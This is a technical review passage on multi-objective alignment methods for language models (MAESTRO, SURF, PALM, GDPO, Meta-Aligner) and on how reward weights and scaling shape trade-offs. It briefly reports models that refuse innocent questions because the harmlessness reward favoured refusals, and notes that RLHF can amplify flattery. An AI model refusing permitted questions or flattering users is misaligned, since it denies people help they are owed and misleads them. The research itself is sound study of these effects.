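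In 2026, Lee and colleagues introduced MAESTRO, which adjusts the distribution during training. It has the form of a game between the policy and an adversary, an algorithm that shifts the distribution towards weights on which the policy scores badly:

maximise over the policy, minimise over α: E[w·r(x,y)], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

Here w is the direction given to the model. Each training step has two parts. The adversary first samples eight prompts with weights from the current distribution, and the policy answers them. For each objective, the algorithm compares the reward of every response with the others in the batch and converts it into a score between 0 and 1, so that an objective with larger numbers does not dominate. Multiplying these scores by the weights and adding them gives a result R for each response. The algorithm then computes

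g_i = average of (R − mean R) × (log w_i − expected log w_i)

and multiplies α_i by exp(−η·g_i), with η = 0.1 for two objectives. If responses do worse than average when objective i has an unusually large weight, g_i is negative and α_i rises. A value of −0.5 raises α_i by about 5%. In the second part of the step, the policy answers 64 prompts with weights from the updated distribution, and PPO trains it on the ordinary weighted reward with a KL penalty.

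The adversary adjusts a distribution over directions because concentrating on the worst one would make training jump whenever the worst direction changed. The distribution shifts toward directions with low scores, but some directions may score badly even under the best possible policy, and the adversary treats these the same as directions where more training would help.

The model receives the weights as plain text, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", along with a short description of each objective. In one example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and advises the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer.

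### How MAESTRO compared

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with adapters on HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and Reddit summaries. The assistant tasks used harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and the summaries used quality and faithfulness. They compared MAESTRO with MORLHF, Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups, Rewards-in-Context and Panacea, usually at eleven directions. On BeaverTails, averaged over five repetitions, they report:

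| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Lowest weighted reward, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | GPU hours, harmless–helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 8.95 |

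The third column gives each method's lowest weighted reward across the eleven directions. MAESTRO leads by a large margin there, as expected from its training objective. Its advantage disappeared on summaries, where its hypervolume was 1.48 and Bone Soups' was 1.47, a difference well within the variation between repetitions. Bone Soups and Panacea also had a higher average weighted reward than MAESTRO on that task.

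Lee and colleagues leave MORLHF out of these numerical comparisons, but judge from plots of the fronts that MAESTRO matches or exceeds it. The eleven MORLHF runs took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 hours each, so one MAESTRO run takes about as much compute as training for a single direction. The saving comes entirely from needing fewer runs. MAESTRO divides its training among all directions but can keep up with models that each train on one, probably because neighbouring directions require similar behaviour, so training on one also helps with the others.

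A drawback of sharing one model is that any behaviour it fails to adapt to the weights receives only the average weight on each objective, which is one half with two objectives. The KL penalty stays at full strength, so it holds this shared behaviour closer to the reference policy than in a model trained on one objective. Dividing β by the number of objectives corrects for this. Doing so improved MAESTRO's fronts, but those runs also allowed a larger total divergence from the reference policy, which may explain part of the gain.

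MAESTRO still ranked first when Lee and colleagues scored the same harmless–helpful responses with reward models that had not been used in training, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the methods based on reinforcement learning. The new scores also revealed a fault in every method on HH-RLHF. With most of the weight on harmlessness, the models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt. The new harmlessness model penalised these refusals, but the one used in training had rewarded them, so a front can look good at one end because the models there have learned to refuse everything.

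MAESTRO's model could also follow weights for a combination of objectives it had not been trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the prompt text to ask for humour and helpfulness. They also ran the reverse test. The responses covered four to five times the range of the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The model had evidently learned something general about following percentages.

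### What each approach costs to use

If only one trade-off is needed and it is already settled, an ordinary MORLHF or MODPO run is enough, and the methods that allow the trade-off to change later save no training time. For two or more trade-offs, a model that takes the reward weights as input needs the least compute to train and run. Separate experts are easier to extend, at least with multi-objective decoding and Rewarded Soups, because adding an objective means training only one more expert. Multi-objective decoding is also the only one of these methods that can use existing models of different sizes.

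The table gives the costs for m objectives and N directions, leaving out the training of reward models.

| Method | Models stored | Training runs | Cost of generating a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, MODPO | N | N | One model |
| Multi-objective decoding | m | m | m models for every token |
| Rewarded Soups | m | m | One model, after averaging parameters for each new direction |
| Bone Soups | m | m, plus short trials to choose b | One model, after averaging parameters for each new direction |
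| Directional Preference Alignment | 1 | One initial model, then four rounds | One model |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | One, in several stages | One model |
| Panacea | 1, with extra parameters for each objective | 1 | One model |
| COS-DPO, MO-ODPO, MAESTRO | 1 | 1 | One model |

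## How far does a change of weights move the results?

In the locked-car example with β = 0.5, moving the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the trained policy's average helpfulness from 1.09 to 1.50. A second step of the same size, to 0.9, raises it only to 1.76. Equal steps in weight usually have unequal effects. A short formula gives the size of the effect for the exact optimum.

### The slope of the optimum

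Hold β fixed and write the optimal policy for direction d as a logarithm:

log π_d(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + Σ_j d_j r_j(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

Now increase one weight, d_j, slightly and leave the others alone. The middle term changes at the rate r_j(x,y)/β. The last term, log Z(x), changes at the rate E[r_j]/β, where the average is over the optimal policy's own responses. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, treats this as a standard property of exponential families, the class of distributions that the optimum belongs to. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

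∂ log π_d(y|x)/∂d_j = (r_j(x,y) − E[r_j])/β

A response therefore gains probability if it scores above the policy's current average on objective j, and loses probability if it scores below. To get the effect on objective i, multiply by π_d and r_i and add up over all responses:

∂E[r_i]/∂d_j = Cov(r_i, r_j)/β

The covariance is positive when responses that score above average on one objective also tend to score above average on the other, and negative when they tend to score below average on the other. With many prompts, the covariance is computed among the responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts.

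With weights d = (0.7, 0.3) and β = 0.5, the policy's helpfulness has a variance of 0.41, and its covariance with harmlessness is −0.45. Raising only the helpfulness weight by 0.1 should therefore raise helpfulness by 0.41 × 0.1/0.5 ≈ 0.08 and lower harmlessness by 0.09. Recomputing the policy at (0.8, 0.3) gives the same changes to two decimal places.

The covariance of a reward with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so raising one weight while β and the other weights stay fixed never lowers that objective's own reward at the optimum. The formula is also symmetric, so adding 0.1 to the harmlessness weight would lower helpfulness by the same 0.09. When two rewards have positive covariance, as helpfulness and verbosity usually do, raising either weight raises both rewards.

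The same reasoning covers any measurable feature of a response, even one that no reward model scores. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states the derivative in this general form, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives an exact version for the whole move from the reference policy to the optimum. For a feature g, the change in its average is

Cov_ref(g, exp(r_d/β)) / Z(x)

with the covariance taken under the reference policy. Let g be 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. At d = (0.7, 0.3) the refusal has the lowest score, so the covariance is negative, and the refusal rate falls from 33% to 11%. By the same formula, if answers that flatter the user tend to earn high rewards, training makes flattery more common even though no weight refers to it.

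These results compare fully optimized policies. A similar covariance governs each step of training, but its sign can flip as the policy changes, as *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) points out.

### Equal steps in weight, unequal steps in results

Most experiments use weights that add up to one, so raising the weight w on objective 1 also lowers the weight on objective 2. The two effects combine:

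dE[r_1]/dw = (Var(r_1) − Cov(r_1, r_2))/β

In the locked-car example, this slope is 2.29 at w = 0.5, 1.72 at 0.7 and 0.93 at 0.9. It falls because the policy's responses vary less as it gives the full instructions more often (29%, 53% and 75% of the time).

Reducing β, the strength of the penalty, shrinks the denominator but also changes the policy, and with it the variance and covariance. A weaker penalty therefore may not increase the effect of the weights everywhere. The table gives average helpfulness at three penalty strengths.

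| β | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.9 | KL divergence at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.50 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.73 |

At β = 2 the steps are small and almost equal, while at β = 0.1 nearly all the change comes in the first step. With no penalty, the best policy would refuse for w below 0.4, recommend a locksmith between 0.4 and 0.6, and give the full instructions above 0.6. The policy at β = 0.1 is similar but shifts a little more gradually from one response to the next. Its slope is 4.4 at w = 0.6 but 0.04 at w = 0.9, where it already gives the full instructions 99.8% of the time.

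*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves a similar rule for the KL divergence, which grows at the rate λ·Var(r_d) as λ = 1/β increases. The divergence therefore also stops growing once the policy has settled on one response.

If changing the weights makes no difference, the penalty may be so strong that the policy barely leaves the reference, or so weak that the policy has settled on one answer for each prompt. Sampling several answers to the same prompt helps to tell these cases apart, because a settled policy gives nearly the same answer each time. A real model also answers many prompts, and its answers switch at different weights for different prompts, so its average rewards should change more smoothly than its answer to any single prompt.

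In experiments with language models, results sometimes change steadily with the weights and sometimes unevenly. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) reports that the reward distributions shifted in the expected direction as the weights went from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1). *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) gives an uneven example, in which Alpaca-7B was asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, using multi-objective decoding with one reward for quality and another for safety. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) gave almost the same answer as (0, 1), apart from a few garbled tokens, while (0.70, 0.30) gave an answer unlike those at either extreme. This is only one prompt, but it shows that a developer who tries only the two extremes and the midpoint could miss an intermediate option.

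### When a larger weight lowers its own reward

If the weights add up to one, the slope above is negative when Cov(r_1, r_2) is larger than Var(r_1). This requires the two rewards to be positively correlated and the second to vary more than the first.

Suppose both reward models measure the same thing on different scales, so that r_2 = 3·r_1. The weighted reward is then

w·r_1 + (1−w)·3·r_1 = (3 − 2w)·r_1

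Moving weight to r_1 shrinks the multiplier, which weakens the total push away from the reference policy. Suppose β = 1 and two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, with r_1 equal to 1 for one and 0 for the other. At w = 0.2 the multiplier is 2.6, and the policy picks the better response 93% of the time. At w = 0.8 the multiplier is 1.4, and the policy picks it 80% of the time. Quadrupling the weight on r_1 therefore lowers its average from 0.93 to 0.80.

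Scaling the two rewards to have the same spread prevents this, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. But the spreads have to be equal across the current policy's responses, so scaling based on the reference policy's responses may stop working as training moves the policy away from the reference.

The order is restored if the KL penalty counts as part of each objective, as it does in the version of the reward vector that Xiong and Singh use. Write

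J_i = E[r_i] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

When the weights add up to one, the optimal policy for w maximises w·J_1 + (1−w)·J_2. Take a smaller weight w and a larger weight w′. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

w·J_1(w) + (1−w)·J_2(w) ≥ w·J_1(w′) + (1−w)·J_2(w′)

w′·J_1(w′) + (1−w′)·J_2(w′) ≥ w′·J_1(w) + (1−w′)·J_2(w)

Multiply the first line by (1−w′) and the second by (1−w), then add them. The J_2 terms cancel, which leaves

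(w′ − w)·(J_1(w′) − J_1(w)) ≥ 0

so J_1 can't fall when its weight rises. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, prove this and the matching result that J_2 can't rise. In the example with two responses, J_1 goes up from 0.49 to 0.61, because the KL divergence drops by more than the raw reward does.

The gap between the raw rewards, E[r_1] − E[r_2], also increases as weight shifts from r_2 to r_1, since the penalty cancels when one J is subtracted from the other. Its slope is Var(r_1 − r_2)/β. With three or more objectives, shifting weight from objective j to objective i guarantees only that i gains relative to j, and both may fall if a third objective benefits.

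A plot of raw rewards can therefore look out of order even when every model is optimal for its weights. A developer who sees this should check each model's KL divergence before concluding that training has failed.

### Spacing models evenly along the front

Researchers usually draw a front by training models at evenly spaced weights, such as 0, 0.2 and 0.4. When the results change unevenly with the weight, some models come out nearly identical and wide stretches of the front have no models. Jiang and colleagues treat the front as the path of the point (J_1, J_2) as w goes from 0 to 1. They call the point's rate of movement the traversal speed, v(w).

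The earlier results give this speed directly. At the optimum, a tiny change in the policy leaves w·J_1 + (1−w)·J_2 unchanged, so the gain in J_1 and the loss in J_2 must be in the ratio (1−w) to w. Together they make up the slope of the gap, Var(r_1 − r_2)/β. J_1 therefore rises at (1−w) times that slope and J_2 falls at w times it, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

v(w) = √(w² + (1−w)²) · Var(r_1 − r_2)/β

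Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the arc length s(w), the distance travelled along the front so far. Dividing by the total length gives Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1), the fraction of the front already covered. To place N + 1 models at equal distances, read this curve backwards and train at the weights

w_n = Φ⁻¹(n/N), for n = 0, 1, …, N

For five models in the locked-car example, the rule gives these weights:

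| β | Weights for equal distances | Largest gap ÷ smallest gap with weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.395, 0.50, 0.605, 1 | 18 |

At β = 0.1, the three middle models all need weights between 0.39 and 0.61, because almost the whole front lies there.

For a language model, nobody knows the speed before training. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm, SURF, estimates the curve while the models train:

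1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train one model at each for a short time.
2. Measure the distance between the scores of neighbouring models, and add these distances up to estimate s(w).
3. Fit a smooth rising curve through the estimates and move Φ part of the way towards it, typically by 30%.
4. Read off new weights, continue training each model from where it stopped, and return to step 2.

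For two objectives, they prove that the error in Φ shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N², under assumptions about how smooth the front is and how accurate the training is. The rule spaces models only along the part of the front that weighted sums can reach.

### How SURF performed

Jiang and colleagues first tested SURF on small reinforcement-learning problems. In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent on a grid chooses between nearby treasure and more valuable treasure that takes longer to reach. With 16 evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring solutions was 17.2 times the smallest, and SURF reduced this to 1.45 times. It also doubled the hypervolume, because the evenly spaced weights had missed much of the front. In a problem about dividing time between fishing and collecting wood, evenly spaced weights gave a ratio of only 1.75, which SURF lowered to 1.12 with almost no change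 in hypervolume.

Averaging parameters, as in Rewarded Soups, gave the most even spacing on Deep Sea Treasure, with a ratio of 1.04, but its solutions fell short of the Pareto front. Even spacing is therefore useful only alongside a measure of solution quality.

For the language-model test, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with PPO and adapters to write short summaries of Reddit posts. One reward model scored the quality of the summary and the other its faithfulness to the post, and β was 0.05. Both methods trained models at six weights, starting from a shared model trained for 10 epochs at equal weights, and gave each of the six a further 12 epochs. SURF took over the evenly spaced models after five of these epochs and adjusted the four middle weights after each of the remaining seven. These are the results with the KL penalty included in the objectives:

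| | Rewarded Soups | Even weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap ÷ smallest gap | 161.20 ± 15.27 | 5.89 ± 1.15 | 2.93 ± 5.35 |
| Standard deviation of gaps ÷ average gap | 1.69 ± 0.26 | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.17 |
| Hypervolume | 0.75 ± 0.30 | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 4.03 ± 0.35 |

Leaving the penalty out of the scores hardly changes the spacing. Without the penalty, the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest is 6.01 for even weights and 2.89 for SURF.

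The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over ten batches of only 64 prompts each. The gap ratio is especially noisy because it depends on just two gaps. It can't be less than 1, so a deviation of 5.35 around 2.93 means at least one batch gave a much larger ratio. The second row uses all the gaps and is better evidence that SURF spaced the models more evenly. The gain in hypervolume, 0.27, is smaller than either method's standard deviation.

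The deviations also measure only variation between batches of prompts. Each evenly weighted model was trained only once, so the deviations do not measure how much the results would change if training were repeated. The prompts came from the training split, and the reward models used in training also graded the summaries. The test supports the idea on one small model but is too limited to show how much SURF would help a larger one.

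Rewarded Soups did far worse here than in Rame and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-7B, where it nearly matched MORLHF. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model and short training may be the reason.

Which models count as evenly spaced also depends on the units of the rewards. Doubling the scale of the faithfulness reward and halving its weight would leave the weighted sum the same but stretch the front in one direction, changing the distances between models. With three objectives, the front is a surface instead of a curve, and Jiang and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

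### Sharing one model between nearby weights

Evenly spaced results matter for showing what trade-offs are available. A provider who wants to serve many users with a few models is concerned instead with how much each user loses by getting a model trained for someone else's weights.

By the exact solution for a single reward, this loss is β times the KL divergence of the model from the user's own optimal policy. In the locked-car example at β = 0.5, the best value for a user with w = 0.9 is 1.40. The policy trained for w = 0.7 falls short by 0.063, and the one trained for w = 0.8 by only 0.013. For a small mismatch δ between the weights, the loss is about

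δ²·Var(r_1 − r_2)/(2β)

so halving a small mismatch cuts the loss to about a quarter. The loss is also small wherever the traversal speed is low, since both depend on the same variance.

Kim and colleagues prove in general that a model trained at one set of reward weights is nearly optimal for similar weights. Their algorithm, PALM, uses this result to avoid unnecessary training. At each point on a grid of weights, it uses the existing models to calculate an upper limit on how well a new model could do. It trains a new model only where the existing ones might fall too far short of that limit, and finally discards redundant models.

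On a task with four rewards, the grid had 14,911 points, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and kept five. Across four tasks, its sets of models generally had a smaller worst-case loss than sets of the same size chosen with evenly spaced or random weights. However, PALM had to train extra models that it did not keep, which the other two methods did not.

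## What does a weight mean, and how is one chosen?

Weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness mean that gaining one unit of helpfulness makes up for losing 2.33 units of harmlessness. But a unit has no fixed meaning, because the size of a reward depends on the labels and on how developers fitted the reward model. One objective can therefore influence training much more than another with the same weight.

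### How the labels set the scale

In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the reward gap between two responses depends on how often labellers agree on which is better. Suppose 95% of labellers say that one response is more harmless, and 60% say that the other is more helpful. The fitted gaps are log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for harmlessness and log(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.4 for helpfulness. With equal weights, harmlessness has about seven times as much influence on the choice between the two. The gaps cancel only if the weights are about 0.12 on harmlessness and 0.88 on helpfulness.

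High agreement between labellers can result from a large difference between the responses, clear instructions or careful labelling. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators rated answers on five attributes. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three ratings of each answer that agreed most. A similar clean-up of comparison data would widen the gaps in a Bradley–Terry reward, giving helpfulness more influence at the same weight even though it had not become more important.

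The HelpSteer2 reward models predict ratings from 0 to 4, so the size of a gap doesn't depend on agreement in this way. But correctness ratings still vary more than coherence ratings, with standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.65, because most of the answers were coherent. With equal weights, a typical difference in correctness changes the total about twice as much as a typical difference in coherence.

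### Rescaling the rewards

The most common remedy is to standardise each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation s_i. A weight of d_i on the standardised reward equals a weight of d_i/s_i on the original, so doubling the original reward no longer changes its contribution to the sum. However, standardising discards the overall strength of the preferences. It gives an objective on which all the responses are nearly equal the same spread as one on which they differ greatly, and it amplifies any noise in the nearly equal scores.

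The standard deviation also has to be measured among responses to the same prompt. A Bradley–Terry reward can shift by any amount from one prompt to the next without affecting training, but those shifts change the standard deviation over a whole dataset. If a reward has a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and its average has a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, the overall standard deviation is √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2. Dividing by 3.2 instead of 1 would needlessly cut the objective's influence by about two thirds.

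Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest reward and divides by the range, so every reward lies between 0 and 1. The scale depends only on the lowest and highest rewards. If ordinary responses score between 0 and 2 and one garbled response scores −8, the range grows from 2 to 10, and the objective loses four fifths of its influence on ordinary responses.

Ranks are less sensitive to outliers. They also stay the same under any change of scale that preserves the order of the responses, but they discard the size of every gap. Lee and colleagues use a smoothed rank that keeps some of this information:

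smoothed rank of y = average over the other responses y′ of σ(τ·(r_i(y) − r_i(y′)))

They use τ = 1, whereas a very large τ would give ordinary ranks. The table shows the scores of the three locked-car responses at equal weights, with each reward rescaled across those three responses.

| Scaling | Full instructions | Locksmith answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Standardised | −0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
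| Min–max | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ranks from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed ranks, τ = 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The locksmith answer comes second on both objectives, so ordinary ranks give it the same total as the two extremes. It is a good compromise because it is closer to the best response than to the worst on each objective, but ordinary ranks don't record those distances.

Lee and colleagues' fronts changed little when they replaced the smoothed ranks with min–max scaling. But in MAESTRO only the adversary uses the ranks, so the results don't show how well a policy would learn from them.

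### Normalising before or after the sum

GRPO already normalises rewards, but only after adding them up. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), first normalises each reward within the group of responses to a prompt, then adds the results:

A_i(y) = (r_i(y) − group mean of r_i) / (group standard deviation of r_i)

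A(y) = Σ_i w_i·A_i(y)

A final step subtracts the mean of A over the whole batch of prompts and divides by its standard deviation, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

For example, a group might have two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, with the first response failing both tests. GRPO gives the responses −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second passes one test or both. Before its final step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 if the second passes one test, but −1.41 and 1.41 if it passes both, so passing both has twice the effect.

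GDPO also helps with the cancelled weights described earlier. In that example, a group of eight responses had four short ones and no correct answers, and GRPO turned a brevity weight of 0.1 into values of +1 and −1. Under GDPO, brevity contributes +0.1 and −0.1 in this group, and correctness contributes nothing. In another group, where half the answers are correct and all have the same length, a correctness weight of 0.9 gives +0.9 and −0.9. The final step divides the values in both groups by the same number, so correctness keeps nine times the influence of brevity. However, if no group in the batch contained a correct answer, this division would return the brevity values to +1 and −1.

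Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can learn from a group of three responses where the first two pass only one test and the third passes only the other. With equal weights it can't, because the two normalised rewards for each response sum to zero. GRPO also learns nothing from this group, because all three totals are 1.

GDPO changes the meaning of a weight. Before the final step, the weight on the original reward is w_i/s_i, where s_i is now the standard deviation within one group, so the relative weights of the rewards differ between prompts and change during training. For example, s_i is 0.24 if one answer in a group of 16 is correct and 0.5 if eight are, so a correct answer to the harder problem counts about twice as much. Because the weights vary, the exact formula for the optimum of a fixed weighted sum no longer applies. With fitted reward models, GDPO could also magnify meaningless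 differences between nearly equal responses. Liu and colleagues used rule-based rewards, so they did not test this risk.

In their first experiment, models learned to call software tools. One reward checked the format and ranged from 0 to 1, while the other checked correctness and ranged from −3 to 3. The plain sum used with GRPO therefore gave correctness six times the range. These are averages over five runs:

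| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens, and tested three models on five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. Its largest advantage in accuracy was on AIME, a set of competition problems, where DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. The model had solved 29.8% before this training, so GDPO mainly avoided a loss of accuracy while making the answers much shorter.

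Normalising did not make the weights easy to use. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed with either method. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They explain that the length limit is much easier to meet than correctness, so the model satisfies it first at almost any weight.

Giving credit for length only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under this rule, lowering the length weight steadily increased that share, as a developer would expect.

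Other researchers have discussed and used GDPO. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, presents it as a solution to the loss of information in GRPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it with a weighted sum to train a model that searches for information.

### Picking from results or asking the user

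A developer can choose weights without interpreting them by training models at several settings, measuring how each one behaves and picking one. The developer might, for example, choose between a model that refuses fewer innocent questions and one that gives dangerous advice less often. The chosen weights may not suit a different pair of reward models, however.

Weights chosen by users also depend on the units of the rewards. The percentages in a MAESTRO prompt weight the scores of two reward models, whose scales users never see. If its developers retrained it with the harmlessness reward doubled, a request for equal weights would set the same trade-off as a request for 67% harmlessness and 33% helpfulness did before.

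Raising a weight may also lower the corresponding score. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this sometimes happened with Rewards-in-Context. Users would probably learn more from sample answers at several settings than from percentages.

### Predicting weights for each prompt

The right balance may depend on the question. Harmlessness matters more in a question about explosives than in one about yoghurt, but a fixed direction applies the same exchange rate to both. Xu and colleagues' method, also called Meta-Aligner, trains a small network to read each prompt and predict weights for it. It repeats these steps:

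1. The network predicts weights, and the language model uses them as an extra input when it writes a response.
2. Reward models score the responses, and the method keeps the best 70%.
3. The language model trains to reproduce the responses it kept.
4. The weight network learns to predict weights that make those responses more likely, and that also stay close to a set of reference weights.

The reference weights come from the response's own rewards:

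reference weight on objective k = exp(r_k/τ) / Σ_l exp(r_l/τ)

Here τ controls how strongly the largest reward dominates, and Xu and colleagues usually set it to 0.5. In the locked-car example, the reference weight on helpfulness would be 98% for the full instructions, 50% for the locksmith answer and 2% for the refusal. The prompt is the same each time, so these weights describe the response the model happened to write, not the right weighting for the question.

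The reference weights also depend on where each reward's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every harmlessness reward would have no effect on ordinary training, but it would lower the locksmith answer's reference weight on helpfulness from 50% to 12%.

When Xu and colleagues used the reference weights directly instead of the network's predictions, the results were worse than with random weights. They conclude that static weights are inadequate, but mismatched reward scales could also explain the result. They describe τ as a way to calibrate those scales, and it strongly affected the front for summaries.

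In tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the full method's fronts were mostly better than those of Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context. The researchers drew these fronts by supplying a range of weights themselves, so the comparison shows how well the language model follows weights but not whether the network predicts suitable ones.

### Estimating weights from what annotators mention

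Xiong and Singh propose learning the weights from annotators. Each annotator sees two responses, names the objective on which they differ most, and says which response is better on that objective. Write α_i for the unknown weight on objective i, and g_i for the size of the reward gap:

g_i = |r_i(x,y_w) − r_i(x,y_l)|

P(annotator names objective i) = exp(α_i·g_i) / Σ_j exp(α_j·g_j)

An objective is thus more likely to get a mention if it has a large weight, a large gap or both. In each round, the algorithm fits the reward models to the preferences collected so far and uses them to compute the gaps. It then looks for the non-negative weights, adding up to one, that make the annotators' choices most probable:

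maximise Σ log P(objective named), summed over the labelled pairs

Finally, it averages the new weights with those from earlier rounds. It can do this separately for groups of users with different priorities.

Xiong and Singh's printed formula leaves out the logarithm, which appears to be a mistake because they call the method maximum likelihood. Suppose there are two objectives, every gap is 1, and annotators name the first objective 60% of the time. With the logarithm, the estimate is α = (0.70, 0.30), which predicts exactly 60%. Without it, the estimate is (1, 0), because the sum of plain probabilities always increases as the prediction for the more common choice becomes more extreme.

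The method assumes that annotators mention important objectives more often. But in Xiong and Singh's model, the number of mentions alone is a poor measure of importance. If harmlessness and helpfulness have equal weights but gaps of 3 and 1, harmlessness gets 73% of the mentions. If there are two objectives and both gaps are 1, an objective with zero weight still gets 27%. The estimator corrects for both effects, but only if the gaps it uses are correct.

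Errors in scale therefore carry over to the weights. Suppose noisy labels halve the fitted harmlessness gap in that example, from 3 to 1.5. Weights of 0.67 on harmlessness and 0.33 on the other objective would preserve the original exchange rate. But the estimator returns 0.80 and 0.20, because the weights must fit the same 73% of mentions and still add up to one.

The same restriction limits the probability the model can assign to a mention of any one objective. With two objectives and gaps of 1, that probability can't exceed 73% for either one, whatever the weights. If annotators name harmlessness 90% of the time, the estimator gives it all the weight, even if they also care about helpfulness. Fitting a multiplier on the exponents together with α would allow for annotators who choose more consistently, provided the gaps vary enough between pairs to distinguish the multiplier's effect from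 that of α.

An important objective can also go unmentioned because the responses hardly differ on it. The answers in HelpSteer2 came from stronger models than those in the original HelpSteer dataset, and average coherence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, which Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute to most answers now being coherent. Annotators asked to name the greatest difference between responses would presumably have less reason to mention coherence, although an incoherent answer is no more useful than before.

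The estimator can't recover the weight in such a case, because when g_i is close to zero, exp(α_i·g_i) is close to 1 whatever the value of α_i. The mentions then carry little information about α_i. Xiong and Singh's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that, for every objective, the optimal policy's responses differ from the reference policy's by at least γ on average. The error bound grows in proportion to 1/γ. Xiong and Singh supplied the weights themselves in their language-model experiments, so those results don't test whether mentions reveal importance.

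### Weights in published training recipes

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* gives Kimi k1.5, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, as an example of training with static weights. It does not give their values or say how the developers chose them. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues published both the weights and the reason for them. They combined their reward model's predictions into a "goodness score":

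0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Complexity and verbosity, the other two attributes, got no weight. The NVIDIA researchers chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on prompts from RewardBench. The benchmark has 2,985 tasks, each with a preferred and a rejected response, in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The weights therefore reflect which responses the benchmark's creators preferred and how they mixed the categories. The researchers also used RewardBench to evaluate their reward models, so it was not an independent check on the weights.

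The weights are also a poor guide to how much each objective influences the score. Coherence has 24% of the total weight, but its share falls to about 14% when each weight is multiplied by the standard deviation of that objective's ratings. The split between helpfulness and correctness hardly matters, because their ratings have a correlation of 0.94. Swapping those two weights would typically change the score by about 0.06, while the score has a standard deviation of about 2.

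For PPO, the team standardised the goodness score after adding up the attributes. This changed the strength of the total reward relative to the KL penalty, but not the balance between attributes. For its first round of DPO, the team ignored the goodness score and chose the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the winner, which amounts to putting all the weight on helpfulness.

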